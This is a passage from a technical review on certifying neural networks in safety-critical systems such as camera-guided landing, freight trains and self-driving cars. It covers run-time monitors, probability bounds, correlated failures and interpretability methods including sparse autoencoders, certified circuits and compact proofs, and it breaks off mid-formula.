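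The right requirement may also change while the system is operating. *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues, 2020) considers an aircraft that uses a camera to land. Far from the airport, the worst error is to mistake a motorway for the runway. Near the ground, the worst error is to miss an obstacle, and it hardly matters whether the network labels it a car or a fire truck.

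Researchers often prove local robustness instead. They take an image that the network classifies correctly and prove that no change below a set size to any of its pixels alters the answer. This rules out some failures like the one Kwiatkowska and Zhang show, in which turning one pixel of a dashboard photograph green made a network read a red traffic light as green. But a proof about one input doesn't carry over to another. On one ACAS Xu network, Katz and colleagues proved that no change of up to 0.1 could alter the advisory at three of five chosen inputs, while changes of no more than 0.05 could alter it at the other two.

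Local robustness also poorly matches the conditions that worry pilots. Haze can lighten dark tarmac by 20 steps on a scale of 255, far more than the one step a proof might cover. And the proof assumes that the network's answer for the original image is correct. If the runway network had learned an offset from faulty labels, a verifier could prove that it reliably returns the wrong position for a corner.

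Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using a second network to generate the images. In one of the competition's benchmarks, the network under test uses camera images to steer a taxiing aircraft. The researchers joined it to an image generator controlled by four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that change the appearance of the scene. The verifier can then check ranges of positions instead of changes to single photographs. With the same approach, engineers could write a requirement that the runway network must place each corner within two pixels of where the generator drew it, for every position in the approach corridor.

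The resulting proof covers only images that the generator can draw. If the generator cannot draw a wet runway under a low sun, the proof does not cover that scene. Engineers would still have to show that the generator reproduces everything that matters in real images, and they can only do that by testing it against real images.

### A simple monitor around a complex network

Engineers can check each output during operation instead of proving in advance that every output is safe. The runway network's monitor could calculate the aircraft's position from the four corners and compare it with satellite navigation and with the position a moment earlier. If the difference exceeded a set limit, the aircraft would abandon the approach and climb away. The monitor would be a short conventional program that engineers could specify, review and test in the usual way.

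An even simpler monitor would check only that the four corners could belong to a real runway, but it would miss dangerous errors. Four corners have eight coordinates, and the camera's position and orientation have six unknowns, so a possible set of corners has to meet only two independent conditions. The network could meet both even if it returned the corners of a parallel runway of the same size, or placed the right runway half a kilometre too far away. The monitor therefore requires information from a source besides the network's output.

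Other monitors look for signs that the network may be unreliable on a given input. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) examines estimates of the network's uncertainty and tests of whether an input differs from the training data. Some monitors use the network's internal features for this. Valentin warns that simple tests often give similar scores to familiar and unfamiliar inputs. It is also unclear what should count as unfamiliar. If the training images include haze and wet runways but never both together, a monitor might reject the combination even though the network handles it well. Forsberg and colleagues cite a comparison in which the methods that rejected the most wrong answers also flagged more of the right ones as doubtful.

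### When the probabilities can be multiplied

Littlewood and Rushby showed how a simple monitor can support a much stronger claim than tests of the network alone, using the idea of "possibly perfect" software. Let p_N be the probability that the network gives dangerous guidance on a randomly chosen landing. Let p_M be the probability that the monitor is imperfect, meaning that on some landing it would let dangerous guidance through. The landing can go wrong in this way only if the network fails and the monitor is imperfect, so

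P(dangerous guidance gets through) ≤ p_N × p_M

Suppose the network completes 30,000 independent test landings without dangerous guidance. By the 3/λ rule, this supports a p_N of 10⁻⁴ with 95 per cent confidence. If engineers can also justify a p_M of 10⁻³, the bound is 10⁻⁷ per landing. To demonstrate that figure by testing the complete system, they would need 30 million landings without a failure.

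The multiplication works because the monitor either contains a flaw or doesn't, and this stays the same on every landing. Fog may make the network more likely to fail, but it can't make the monitor more likely to contain a flaw. If the monitor instead failed on one landing in 1,000, multiplying would also give 10⁻⁷, but that could be wrong because the fog that misled the network might defeat the monitor too. In the worst case, the monitor would fail on every landing where the network failed, and the true probability of both failing would be 10⁻⁴.

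Assessors never know p_N and p_M exactly, and their doubts about the two may be related. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the designers misunderstood the landing task. If they did, p_N is 10⁻³ and p_M is 10⁻². Otherwise, the values are 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. The averages are about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.1 × 10⁻³, and multiplying them gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. The true average probability, found by multiplying p_N and p_M in each case before averaging, is about 10⁻⁶. This is about eight times higher because the same misunderstanding raises both values.

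A p_M of 10⁻³ is also hard to justify. An engineer who relied on the history of similar products would need about 3,000 comparable monitors without a flaw. A short program is a good candidate for formal proof, but the proof would not show whether the monitor has the right limit and a trustworthy second source of position. Under Littlewood and Rushby's definition, a monitor with an inadequate check is imperfect even if it carries out that check perfectly.

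The bound also leaves out false alarms. If the monitor rejects good guidance, the aircraft abandons a safe approach, which has its own risks. Tightening the limit to catch more errors usually causes more false alarms, so a monitor can compensate for a network's occasional errors but not for frequent ones.

### When no simple monitor will do

When a monitor rejects an output, the system needs a safe fallback. An aircraft can climb away from a bad approach, but not repeatedly if it is short of fuel. A car can usually stop, though stopping in a fast lane may cause an accident. Trains are better placed, because conventional signalling already keeps them apart. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) propose a driverless freight train in which conventional software handles control and protection, and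 learned components only detect obstacles. They consider this design certifiable up to 120 kilometres per hour, but reject it for high-speed passenger trains because nobody has shown that obstacle detection is reliable enough at higher speeds.

Even in the slower train, the monitor can't be a simple program that checks whether the track is clear, because that check is the task that required a neural network. Waymo's cars had the same problem. A programmer could easily write a rule against passing a school bus with its stop arm out, but another part of the car has to recognise the bus and the arm before the rule can apply.

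A monitor can sometimes work without identifying what it detects. For example, a radar with conventional processing may detect something large ahead, which is enough reason to brake. This would not have solved the school bus problem, because the cars detected a way around the bus and the danger came from children who might step into the road.

### Redundant networks that fail together

Designers who cannot find a simple monitor may use several learned components and compare their outputs. Peleska and colleagues' train has three obstacle detection modules, each with two channels. If the modules disagree, the train falls back to a safe state. Peleska and colleagues calculate that this design would keep the hazard rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour even with cameras alone, provided that the channels fail independently.

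Engineers once hoped to make conventional software safer in the same way, by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) calculated how much this depends on the versions failing independently. Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and the system receives one input per second. The probability that two or more versions fail together within an hour is about 10⁻⁸ if their failures are independent, but could be as high as about 10⁻², a million times higher, if they are not.

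Testing cannot easily establish which figure is right. In another of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A tester who ran the system for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure. An engineer who then assumed that the versions fail independently would calculate a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, more than 300 times too low. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict.

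Neural networks trained on similar data can fail together because the same conditions make them all worse, even if they have no particular mistake in common. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 image classifiers were wrong on about 24 per cent of ordinary photographs and 80 per cent of pixelated ones. If their errors were completely independent within each group of photographs, three of them would all be wrong on about 1.4 per cent of the ordinary photographs, but on 51 per cent of the pixelated ones.

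This matters most when the target is strict. If three obstacle detectors each miss one obstacle in 1,000, independently of one another, all three miss the same obstacle once in a billion cases. If one in a hundred of each detector's misses comes from a condition that blinds all three, they miss together once in 100,000 cases, which is 10,000 times as often. Adding a fourth detector with the same weakness would hardly help. Peleska and colleagues suggest combining different types of sensor, such as cameras, radar and infrared, which is more promising because the same weather affects them differently. But a designer who claims that the sensors fail independently still needs evidence from the conditions in which they are most likely to fail together.

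### Guarding the network or assuring it

Bloomfield and Rushby have made the most general case for relying on architecture. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020) they argued that each step in a safety case should be deductive, meaning that its conclusion must be true if the claims supporting it are true. An engineer who argues that a landing system is safe because its network passed a test must then also state and support the claim that the test covered every condition that matters.

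Bloomfield and Rushby applied this approach to machine learning in *Assurance of AI Systems from a Dependability Perspective* (2024). They argue that traditional assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of how critical components behave, and that this is infeasible for neural networks. They therefore recommend that designers trust the network as little as possible and surround it with simpler components, ideally ones that engineers can verify by conventional means. Like people who want networks explained, they hold that critical components must be understood, but they conclude that the network should not be a critical component.

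They accept that this is often impossible to fully achieve, since a guard for a driverless car may need machine learning to see other vehicles. For such guards they recommend combining several measures, including diverse components, very narrow operating conditions and explanations. Explanation therefore still has a role where a simple monitor is unavailable.

Peleska and colleagues rely more on the network itself, using the internal structure of an image classifier to divide its possible inputs into classes and then drawing statistical tests from each class. They think engineers must know this structure to show that the tests have covered the network, but knowing it falls well short of knowing what the network's features mean. Forsberg and colleagues give another reason to doubt that guards are practical. They sketched a landing system with several monitors and concluded that both the network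 and its monitors would be extremely difficult to design, and that only the most valuable uses of neural networks would justify the effort.

Bloomfield and Rushby's position is stronger when the guard needs less perception. For ACAS Xu, the guard could use the original table or a few rules about distance and direction. For the runway network, it could use satellite navigation, though an airline might then ask why it needs the camera. The camera is most useful when satellite signals are jammed or missing, but the guard then has no second source to check it against.

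### Which claims about the network remain

A proof can replace an explanation where engineers can state the property exactly, as with a limit on a steering command. With a suitable monitor and a safe fallback, the maker of a landing system also doesn't have to claim that the network finds the corners correctly in every image, or explain why it sometimes doesn't. The maker still has to show how often the network fails, because the bound depends on p_N and because too many abandoned approaches would make the system useless. The maker must also know whether the network tends to fail when the monitor's other source is unavailable, which test flights with satellite navigation working normally would not show.

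The claim that engineers may need to understand the network still holds almost in full for a pedestrian detector in a car that has no other way to detect people. A proof can show that small changes to chosen images do not alter the network's answer, and a simple program can ensure that the car brakes for every pedestrian the network detects. Neither provides evidence that the network will detect an unfamiliar person in clothing or a posture that the tests did not include.

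## Looking inside a network for evidence an assessor can use

Knowing which features a pedestrian detector uses could show an engineer which people it might miss. If it relied on the shape of moving legs, for example, the engineer would know to test it on people in wheelchairs or long coats. Researchers have begun to look for such features in networks that land aircraft, drive cars and classify medical images. Their methods can suggest tests and reveal some features that a network should not rely on, but the evidence so far supports only narrow claims.

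### Heat maps and their limits

Heat maps are the easiest explanation of an output to produce. Many methods calculate how strongly the output would respond to a slight change in each part of the image, then colour the parts accordingly. A map is faithful if the regions it highlights are the ones that influenced the network, but an unfaithful map can still look convincing.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven methods on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. They removed patches of each scan in the order of importance given by each method's map, 5 per cent at a time, and recorded the network's confidence. If a map is faithful, confidence should drop sharply early on, leaving a small area under the confidence curve. They also removed patches in random order for comparison.

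The result depended on how the researchers removed the patches. When they painted patches black, the maps scored between 0.346 and 0.358 and the random order scored 0.355, so the test barely separated the maps from random order. Real scans contain nothing like a black patch, so the patches probably disturbed the network wherever they appeared. When the researchers blocked the patches inside the network, so that no calculation used them, the two best maps scored 0.336 against 0.512 for random order. Most of the maps highlighted the lesion in malignant scans, yet their scores differed considerably, so a doctor could not have picked out the faithful ones by eye. The network classified only 57 per cent of test scans correctly, and the methods may rank differently on a more accurate network.

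Even a faithful heat map shows only where the influential pixels are. If it highlights the near end of a runway, the network may have used the painted threshold, the edge between tarmac and grass, or a texture peculiar to one simulator. An assessor would predict different behaviour on a snow-covered runway in each case. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) add in *Driving the Wrong Way* that heat maps can hardly display features such as lighting, weather or the general layout of a scene. In one of the driving networks they studied, the image-processing layers also produced high values in the centre of the picture, which could hide the real signal.

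### Splitting internal activity into features

To find out what a network computes, researchers start from its internal numbers. The runway network holds 384 of them for each patch of the image. It would be convenient if each number stood for one thing, such as blue sky or white paint, but networks usually represent more patterns than they have numbers, so each number takes part in several. Researchers therefore assume that a pattern corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed list of 384 numbers that the network adds in, more or less strongly, when the pattern is present. The patch's list z is then a sum

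z = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + xₘdₘ

in which each d is a direction, or feature, and each x is the strength of that feature in the patch. Researchers also assume that most of the strengths are zero, because a small patch of an image contains only a few of the things the network can represent.

An example with two numbers per patch shows why the second assumption matters. Let the features be d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and let the patch's list be (3, 4). This list equals both 3d₁ + 4d₂ and 5d₃. A program designed to use few active features chooses 5d₃, which is correct if the patch contains the third pattern but not if it contains the first two together. Both options reproduce the list exactly, so reconstruction accuracy cannot show which is correct.

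Nobody knows the directions in advance, so a program has to find them along with the strengths. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe in detail. Its first half turns the list z into strengths, x = max(0, Wz + b), and there are more strengths than numbers in z. Its second half uses the strengths to rebuild the list as ẑ. Training minimises

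‖z − ẑ‖² + λ(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₘ)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt list and the second penalises active features. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest strengths.

The features are unlabelled. To interpret one, a researcher usually collects the image patches that activate it most strongly. If these all show the painted stripes at the end of a runway, the researcher may call it a threshold feature. But the strongest examples can mislead, because the same feature might respond more weakly to pedestrian crossings and car parks. A more demanding check is to edit one thing in an image, such as the colour of a traffic light, and see which features change.

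### Testing whether a feature matters

A network can represent something without using it. In a driving scene that Motzkus and Bernhard analysed, the most active features were not the ones that most affected the choice of path. To test whether a feature matters, researchers change its strength while the network is running and observe the output. They can set the strength to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on a different input.

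Cirillo and colleagues show the third method on a vision transformer that classifies sounds from pictures of their frequencies. They worked with whole parts of the network, but the procedure is the same for a single feature. They ran the network on a recording of a vacuum cleaner and saved its internal values. Then they ran it on a recording of rain and replaced the output of one part of the first layer with the saved values. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network classified the rain as a vacuum cleaner. The same swap in the second or third layer also changed the answer, so these early parts carry information that decides the result.

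The choice of replacement matters for the same reason as in the MRI test. If a feature is never zero in normal operation, setting it to zero puts the network in a state it would never normally reach, and that alone may change the output. An average or a value copied from a real input is usually safer. An assessor should also ask whether the researchers predicted the effect, because almost any change to a network alters its output.

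### The runway network from the inside

Valentin and colleagues chose a design that would be easy to examine. The main part of the runway network is DINOv2-S, a vision transformer that others had already trained on a large general collection of images. Valentin and colleagues trained it further on runway images and added an output head, the final step that turns the patches' lists into four corner positions. The head has only about 1,500 weights, 384 for each corner. It can do little computation, so the lists must already contain the information needed to find the corners. For comparison, they also trained the same design from random starting weights.

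On test images, the pretrained network had a median error of 1.9 pixels and a mean error of 4.4, while the network trained from scratch had a median of 3.2 and a mean of 7.4. Even the pretrained network exceeded the two-pixel limit on nearly half the images. The means are higher than the medians because of a minority of much larger errors, often on images where something hides part of the runway. The researchers made the task easier by cropping every image around the runway, on the assumption that another component would find it first. Where an airport had parallel runways, they also painted a small coloured block in the corner of the image to show which one to locate, and they left that block out of the later analysis.

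They found the features with K-SVD, an older algorithm than the sparse autoencoder. It alternates between choosing the few features that best describe each patch and adjusting the features to fit the patches better. They fitted it to about 237,000 lists from 47,472 test images, mostly from the patches to which the head gave the most weight. This produced 512 features, at most eight of which could be active in any one patch. Using no more than eight features per patch, they reproduced more than 90 per cent of the variation in the lists.

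Next they sorted the features into "content" (structure that belongs to the task) and "style" (incidental appearance). They reasoned that a runway edge looks much the same in all four image sources, whereas the texture of simulated grass appears in only one. For each feature, they measured the share of patches in which it was active in each source, then divided the standard deviation of the four shares by their mean. A feature active in 4, 5, 5 and 6 per cent of patches has a ratio of 0.14, while one active in 0, 0, 1 and 15 per cent has a ratio of 1.6. They labelled features below the median ratio content and those above it style.

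The labels look sensible in the examples shown. The content features respond to threshold markings, tarmac edges and the horizon, and the style features respond to rendering faults and ground textures. But the examples cover eight of the 512 features, and Valentin and colleagues say they slightly curated the selection.

Finally, they estimated how much the head relies on each feature by multiplying the feature's average strength over all patches by how strongly the head's weights respond to the feature's direction. Content features accounted for 82 per cent of the total in the pretrained network and 80 per cent in the one trained from scratch.

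### Where the 82 per cent comes from

Because the cut-off is the median, half the features always count as content features. A network that had learned only the quirks of its simulators would still have 256 of them, the less uneven half. With a fixed limit on the ratio, chosen before the analysis, a network could fail.

The reliance score also favours content features because they are active more often, which has nothing to do with the head. Suppose 256 features are active in 5 per cent of patches in each of four equally large sources, and another 256 are active in 5 per cent of patches in only one source. Each feature in the first group is active four times as often overall, so that group receives 80 per cent of the total score even if the head responds equally to all 512 directions. Real features are less sharply divided, so the share expected if the head responded equally to all features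 is probably lower, but it could still be well above 50 per cent. Repeating the calculation with random head weights would show how much of the 82 per cent reflects training, but Valentin and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

A feature can also have a high reliance score without moving the corners. The head converts the patches' scores into shares, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the shares unchanged. A haze feature that was equally strong in all 256 patches could therefore score highly on reliance without shifting any corner. Conversely, a style feature that appears in one image in a thousand would add almost nothing to the average, but could ruin the landing in which it appears.

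The network trained from scratch had a median error about 70 per cent larger than the other network's, but its reliance on content was practically the same. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the two shares are statistically indistinguishable and cannot explain the difference in performance. An assessor choosing between the two networks would learn much more from the pixel errors.

Most importantly, Valentin and colleagues did not remove any features to see what happened. They leave that to future work, although it would be easy to do for this network. An engineer could delete the style features from every patch's list, run the head again and measure how far the corners move. If they hardly moved, this would be much stronger evidence than the 82 per cent. The test would still show only how the head uses the finished features, not how the transformer's layers compute them from pixels.

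### A monitor that reads the features

Valentin and colleagues also built a run-time monitor that checks whether the features the network needs are present. It averages the patches' lists, giving most weight to the patches that determined the corners, and finds the eight features that best describe the result. It then calculates

P(image is usable) = σ(b + β₁a₁ + … + β₅₁₂a₅₁₂)

where each a is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researchers required b to be zero or negative and every β to be zero or positive. The monitor therefore distrusts an image by default, and each feature it finds can only add to its trust. A penalty on the βs reduced most of them to zero and left 34 features, 78 per cent of them content.

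In a test on ordinary crops and crops from the same images that excluded all four runway corners, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.96, so a randomly chosen ordinary crop had a 96 per cent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen crop without corners. A perfect monitor would have an AUROC of 1, and random guessing would give 0.5.

The monitor's error rate in flight would depend on the score at which it rejects an image, so AUROC does not measure that rate. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a limit that rejected 5 per cent of good images would accept about 20 per cent of those without corners. That may be acceptable if the monitor is one of several checks, but not if it is the only one.

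The test was also easier than the task a pilot would want the monitor to perform, because no network could locate corners in an image that has none. The dangerous cases are those in which the runway is in view but the network misplaces it, for instance because the tarmac is wet or because it locates a parallel runway instead. A parallel runway with good edges and markings would have all the expected features, so the monitor would not flag the error. Valentin and colleagues could have run a more relevant test on data they already had, by checking whether ordinary images with low monitor scores also had larger pixel errors.

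Unlike a comparison with satellite navigation, this monitor needs no second source of position, so it would still work if satellite signals were jammed. But it depends on the same internal lists as the network, so a condition that corrupts those lists may make both fail. An engineer therefore could not treat it as a possibly perfect monitor and multiply the two probabilities. Its main advantage over a statistical test for unusual images is that it identifies which features are missing, and an investigator can start from those.

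### A place in the safety case

Valentin and colleagues designed the study around guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, and describe it as a first piece of evidence about the network's internal representation. At present, it supports roughly the claim that, on test images from four sources, most of the head's weight falls on features that occur about equally often in all four. A safety case could use this to support the slightly larger claim that the network does not rely mainly on the shortcut of recognising which simulator or satellite service produced the image.

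To make the larger claim convincing, the engineers would first need to run the removal test. They would also need images from a real aircraft camera, to see whether the content features appear there as often as in the four sources. Valentin and colleagues point out that if all four sources share something that real flights lack, such as clear skies, the method will label features that depend on it as content. To estimate p for this shortcut from the result, an assessor would also need a trial of the method on networks with planted shortcuts.

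### Removing features from a driving network

Motzkus and Bernhard did carry out a removal test. Their network, GTRS, scores many possible paths for a car. It has separate outputs for matters such as collisions, staying on the road, traffic lights and progress, and it selects the path with the best combined score. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 256 features, 64 of them active at a time, on the values just before the scoring step. They then set to zero one feature that had a harmful influence on several outputs and two others closely correlated with it.

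| Measure (higher is better) | All features | Three removed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |

Inserting the autoencoder had lowered the overall score from 0.524, but the edited network scored higher than the original network too. The three features plainly affect the driving, but it is less clear what they represent, because Motzkus and Bernhard selected them for their effects and do not interpret them. The edited car makes less progress and takes fewer risks, and removing some other set of features might also have made it cautious. An engineer who doesn't know what the three features detect can't say in which scenes the car needed them. Removing features is a promising way to repair a network,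 but the repaired network would need testing from the beginning like any other.

They also found, more usefully for an assessor, that features that respond to a car close ahead influenced the traffic-light output, presumably because a car ahead is often waiting at a red light. The network's traffic-light score was almost perfect, so its test results did not reveal this dependence. An assessor who knows about it can test the network on a red light with no car in front, and on a stopped car where there is no light. As with CLIP and the dollar signs, ordinary tests like these can then show whether the dependence is dangerous.

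In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) checked whether a feature's apparent meaning predicts its effect. They trained a network on 250,000 samples from Waymo's public driving data to plan a path from one front camera, the car's recent motion and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. They then used an image-editing program to change green lights to red, or to add stop signs or pedestrians, leaving everything else the same. In one example, changing the light to red changed the planned path from driving on to a full stop, and a handful of features changed sharply.

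They then took the features that responded most to each edit and strengthened them one at a time in other scenes. If a feature that rises when a light turns red means "stop", strengthening it should make the car brake harder. The effect on braking had the expected direction in 61 per cent of cases, where chance would give 50. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so the response accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in the effect. An engineer who named these features from their responses to the edits would often have been wrong about what they do.

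The features also reflected the image less than one might expect, since the instruction and the car's recent motion alone accounted for about two thirds of the variation in their strength. Gagvani and colleagues report that groups of features reveal the instructed direction with 98.3 per cent accuracy, but this is unsurprising because the network receives the instruction as an input. They also note that the car never drove the planned paths, so the network's earlier decisions never affected its later inputs.

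### Are the features really the network's own?

Both driving studies and the runway study depend on a program that always returns features, whether or not the network uses them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built artificial data from known features so that they could check which ones the autoencoders recovered. Three of four leading kinds of sparse autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, although they reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. On data from real networks, they compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed part of the solution at random. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and the ordinary ones 0.90. When the researchers edited features to change the output, the random versions scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

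Researchers can run a similar check on the network being explained by replacing its weights with random values and seeing whether the heat map changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that two well-known methods fail this test, and that passing it does not prove a method useful. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applies the same idea to sparse features. Autoencoders fitted to transformers with random weights sometimes produced features that automated scoring rated about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. Some features of trained networks clearly come from training, but the usual scores may not show which ones.

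These percentages do not apply to the runway network, whose features came from a different algorithm and reproduced more of the variation. But they do show that a reconstruction above 90 per cent and a page of sensible-looking patches are weak evidence by themselves. Valentin and colleagues say that certification still requires, among other steps, checking whether the features stay the same when the network is retrained.

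### Circuits that survive a change of examples

The same doubt applies to circuits, the groups of connected parts that produce a particular behaviour. To find the circuit for recognising crocodiles, researchers run a network on crocodile photographs and keep the parts that contribute most. If they swap a few of the photographs, they may get a different circuit. An assessor could hardly accept an explanation that depends on which photographs the engineer happened to choose.

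*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical guarantee against this. The method draws 1,000 random subsets of the photographs, leaving out each photograph with a probability of 0.6, and searches for the circuit using each subset. The certified circuit includes every part that appears in more than 95 per cent of the results and excludes every part missing from more than 95 per cent. Parts that meet neither threshold count as undecided and are also left out.

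The guarantee follows from how often a changed photograph could have made a difference. If someone replaces one photograph, the new one appears in only 40 per cent of the subsets, and the other 60 per cent give the same result as before. A part that appeared in 95 per cent of the results must therefore still appear in at least 55 per cent, which is a majority. With two replacements, 64 per cent of the subsets contain at least one new photograph, and the majority is no longer certain. In general, the guarantee covers r changes as long as

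pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ

where p is the probability of leaving out a photograph and τ is the required share of the results. With the settings used for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1. To cover five changes at the same τ, p would have to be about 0.89, so each subset would contain only about one photograph in nine. This is practical only with a large collection.

Anani and colleagues tested circuits for 100 kinds of object in the image classifier ResNet-101 by switching off everything outside each circuit. On ordinary photographs, certified circuits were right 95 per cent of the time using 34 per cent of the network's channels, while conventional circuits were right 83 per cent of the time using 70 per cent. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, certified circuits were right 94 per cent of the time, conventional circuits 60 per cent and the complete network 7 per cent.

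In the last comparison, the researchers tested each circuit only on photographs of its own object. A crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would score 100 per cent, and switching off the parts that recognise other things makes a network more likely to do this. The scores therefore indicate that a circuit contains enough to recognise its object, but not that it would reject other objects or be a safer replacement for the network.

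The guarantee covers only the circuit's stability, and a stable explanation can still be wrong. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses a different problem. It uses verifiers, which prove properties of networks, to derive circuits with guarantees over whole ranges of inputs. This is closer to what a safety case needs, but according to Anani and colleagues it works only for small networks and simple images, such as handwritten digits and traffic signs.

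An assessor also has to consider what certification leaves out. In the circuit for digital watches, the certified parts respond to watch faces and dials. Many of the omitted parts respond to hands and wrists, which often appear in photographs of watches. Leaving out these parts gives a cleaner account of how the network recognises a watch, but they still influence its answers. An engineer needs to know about them to predict whether the network will recognise a watch lying on a table.

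## What a full explanation would require

A full explanation of the watch circuit would include the parts that respond to wrists as well as those that respond to dials. An engineer could use it to predict the network's behaviour on every input that matters, including inputs nobody had tested. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the ideal as a continuous chain of causes from input to output. A certifier would need something easier to check, and this ideal can be divided into five conditions that engineers could test.

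1. The explanation covers all the behaviour that matters. Engineers can measure how much of the network's activity it leaves out, and check whether the omissions affect rare or dangerous cases.
2. It is faithful. Engineers can run the network using only the parts that the explanation mentions and measure how far the output moves.
3. It has no rival that disagrees about safety. Researchers can look for other explanations that pass the same tests, then compare what each one predicts in dangerous conditions.
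4. People or trusted tools can check it. The measure is the amount of work a check takes, in reviewers' hours or in steps of calculation.
5. It survives retraining. Engineers can train the network again from different starting weights, repeat the analysis, and count how much of the explanation still holds.

Researchers have come closest to meeting all five in networks far too small to land an aircraft.

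### Proofs about a network that finds the largest number

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies small transformers trained to read a list of four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. The researchers trained 151 of these networks from different random seeds, each with a single layer and about 8,300 weights. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of lists. There are only 64⁴ possible lists, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can try them all. The researchers could therefore compare the exact accuracy with the accuracy that shorter proofs could guarantee.

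The networks first give each number in the list a share of attention, which grows steeply with the number's size. Adding one to a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4. The networks then copy the numbers into the output in proportion to these shares and answer with the highest-scoring number. In the list 12, 31, 60, 50, the 60 gets over 200,000 times as much attention as the 50. In the list 59, 59, 59, 60, the 60 gets only about 53 per cent of the total, so the network should still answer 60, but by a small margin. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A direct path also carries the last number to the output, but it has almost no effect.

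In this setting, a proof guarantees that a network is right on at least a stated share of all lists. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic steps a computer takes to calculate that share. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 kinds of proof and applied them to all 151 networks. The table gives averages for five of these kinds of proof.

| Method of proof | Arithmetic steps | Guaranteed accuracy |
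|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers and assume the worst of each group | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining the parts | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Simplify the direct path, with a crude limit on the error | 2 million | Under 0.001% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row. A guarantee of 70.2 per cent means that the proof cannot rule out mistakes on the other 29.8 per cent of lists, although the networks get nearly all of them right.

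### Why understanding made the proofs shorter

The 34-million-step proof uses the fact that the network consists of an attention step, a copying step and a direct path, whereas trying every list requires no knowledge of how the network works. Gross and colleagues used this structure to prove that a network must be right on a list if it is right on certain simpler lists, each made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other. To cover 12, 31, 60, 50, the computer checks lists that contain only 60, 50 and 12, and lists that contain only 60, 50 and 31. Many original lists share the same simpler ones, so the work falls by a factor of about four million. The reduction is greater for longer lists. There are about 10¹⁸ lists of ten numbers, but each simpler list would still contain at most three different numbers.

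The next proof also uses what the attention step does. Attention depends almost entirely on size, so numbers far below the largest get very little of it. The computer can group these numbers and check only the worst combination. If the network is right in that case, it is right for the whole group. This makes the proof about 16 times shorter, but the guarantee drops to 70.2 per cent because the worst combination may be one that no real list contains.

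The shorter proofs assume that attention depends only on a number's size. This is very nearly true in all 151 networks, but more so in some than in others. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that this assumption described more faithfully. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends such proofs as a general test of explanations. A researcher turns the explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed accuracy, and a poor explanation gives either a low guarantee or a long calculation.

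These proofs would also suit a certifier because reviewers have to check the reasoning only once. It holds for any weights in a network of this design, so after retraining, engineers need only repeat the calculation. The mechanism also persisted across retraining, since all 151 networks used it.

The guarantees are still far too weak for a safety case. Even the 95.3 per cent proof allows for nearly 800,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million lists. The task was also unusually easy to specify, because everyone agrees on which of four numbers is the largest.

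### How small unexplained errors accumulate

The last row of the table is the most striking. The direct path has almost no effect on the answer, yet the proof that simplified it and set only a crude limit on the resulting error guaranteed practically nothing. With a more careful limit for the same path, the guarantee was 63.3 per cent.

A proof must cover the worst case for anything it does not describe. In the attention step, the pattern that responds to size is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. The network produces this pattern by multiplying several tables of numbers together, and Gross and colleagues tried to simplify each table separately. Every simplification was nearly right, but they could not explain why the remaining errors do not reinforce one another, so the proof had to allow for the case where they do. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude above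 the true error, which made the guarantee worthless.

Deeper networks make this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out the calculation for a network with many layers. If ε is the largest possible error after one layer, the largest possible error after the next is

Kε + δ

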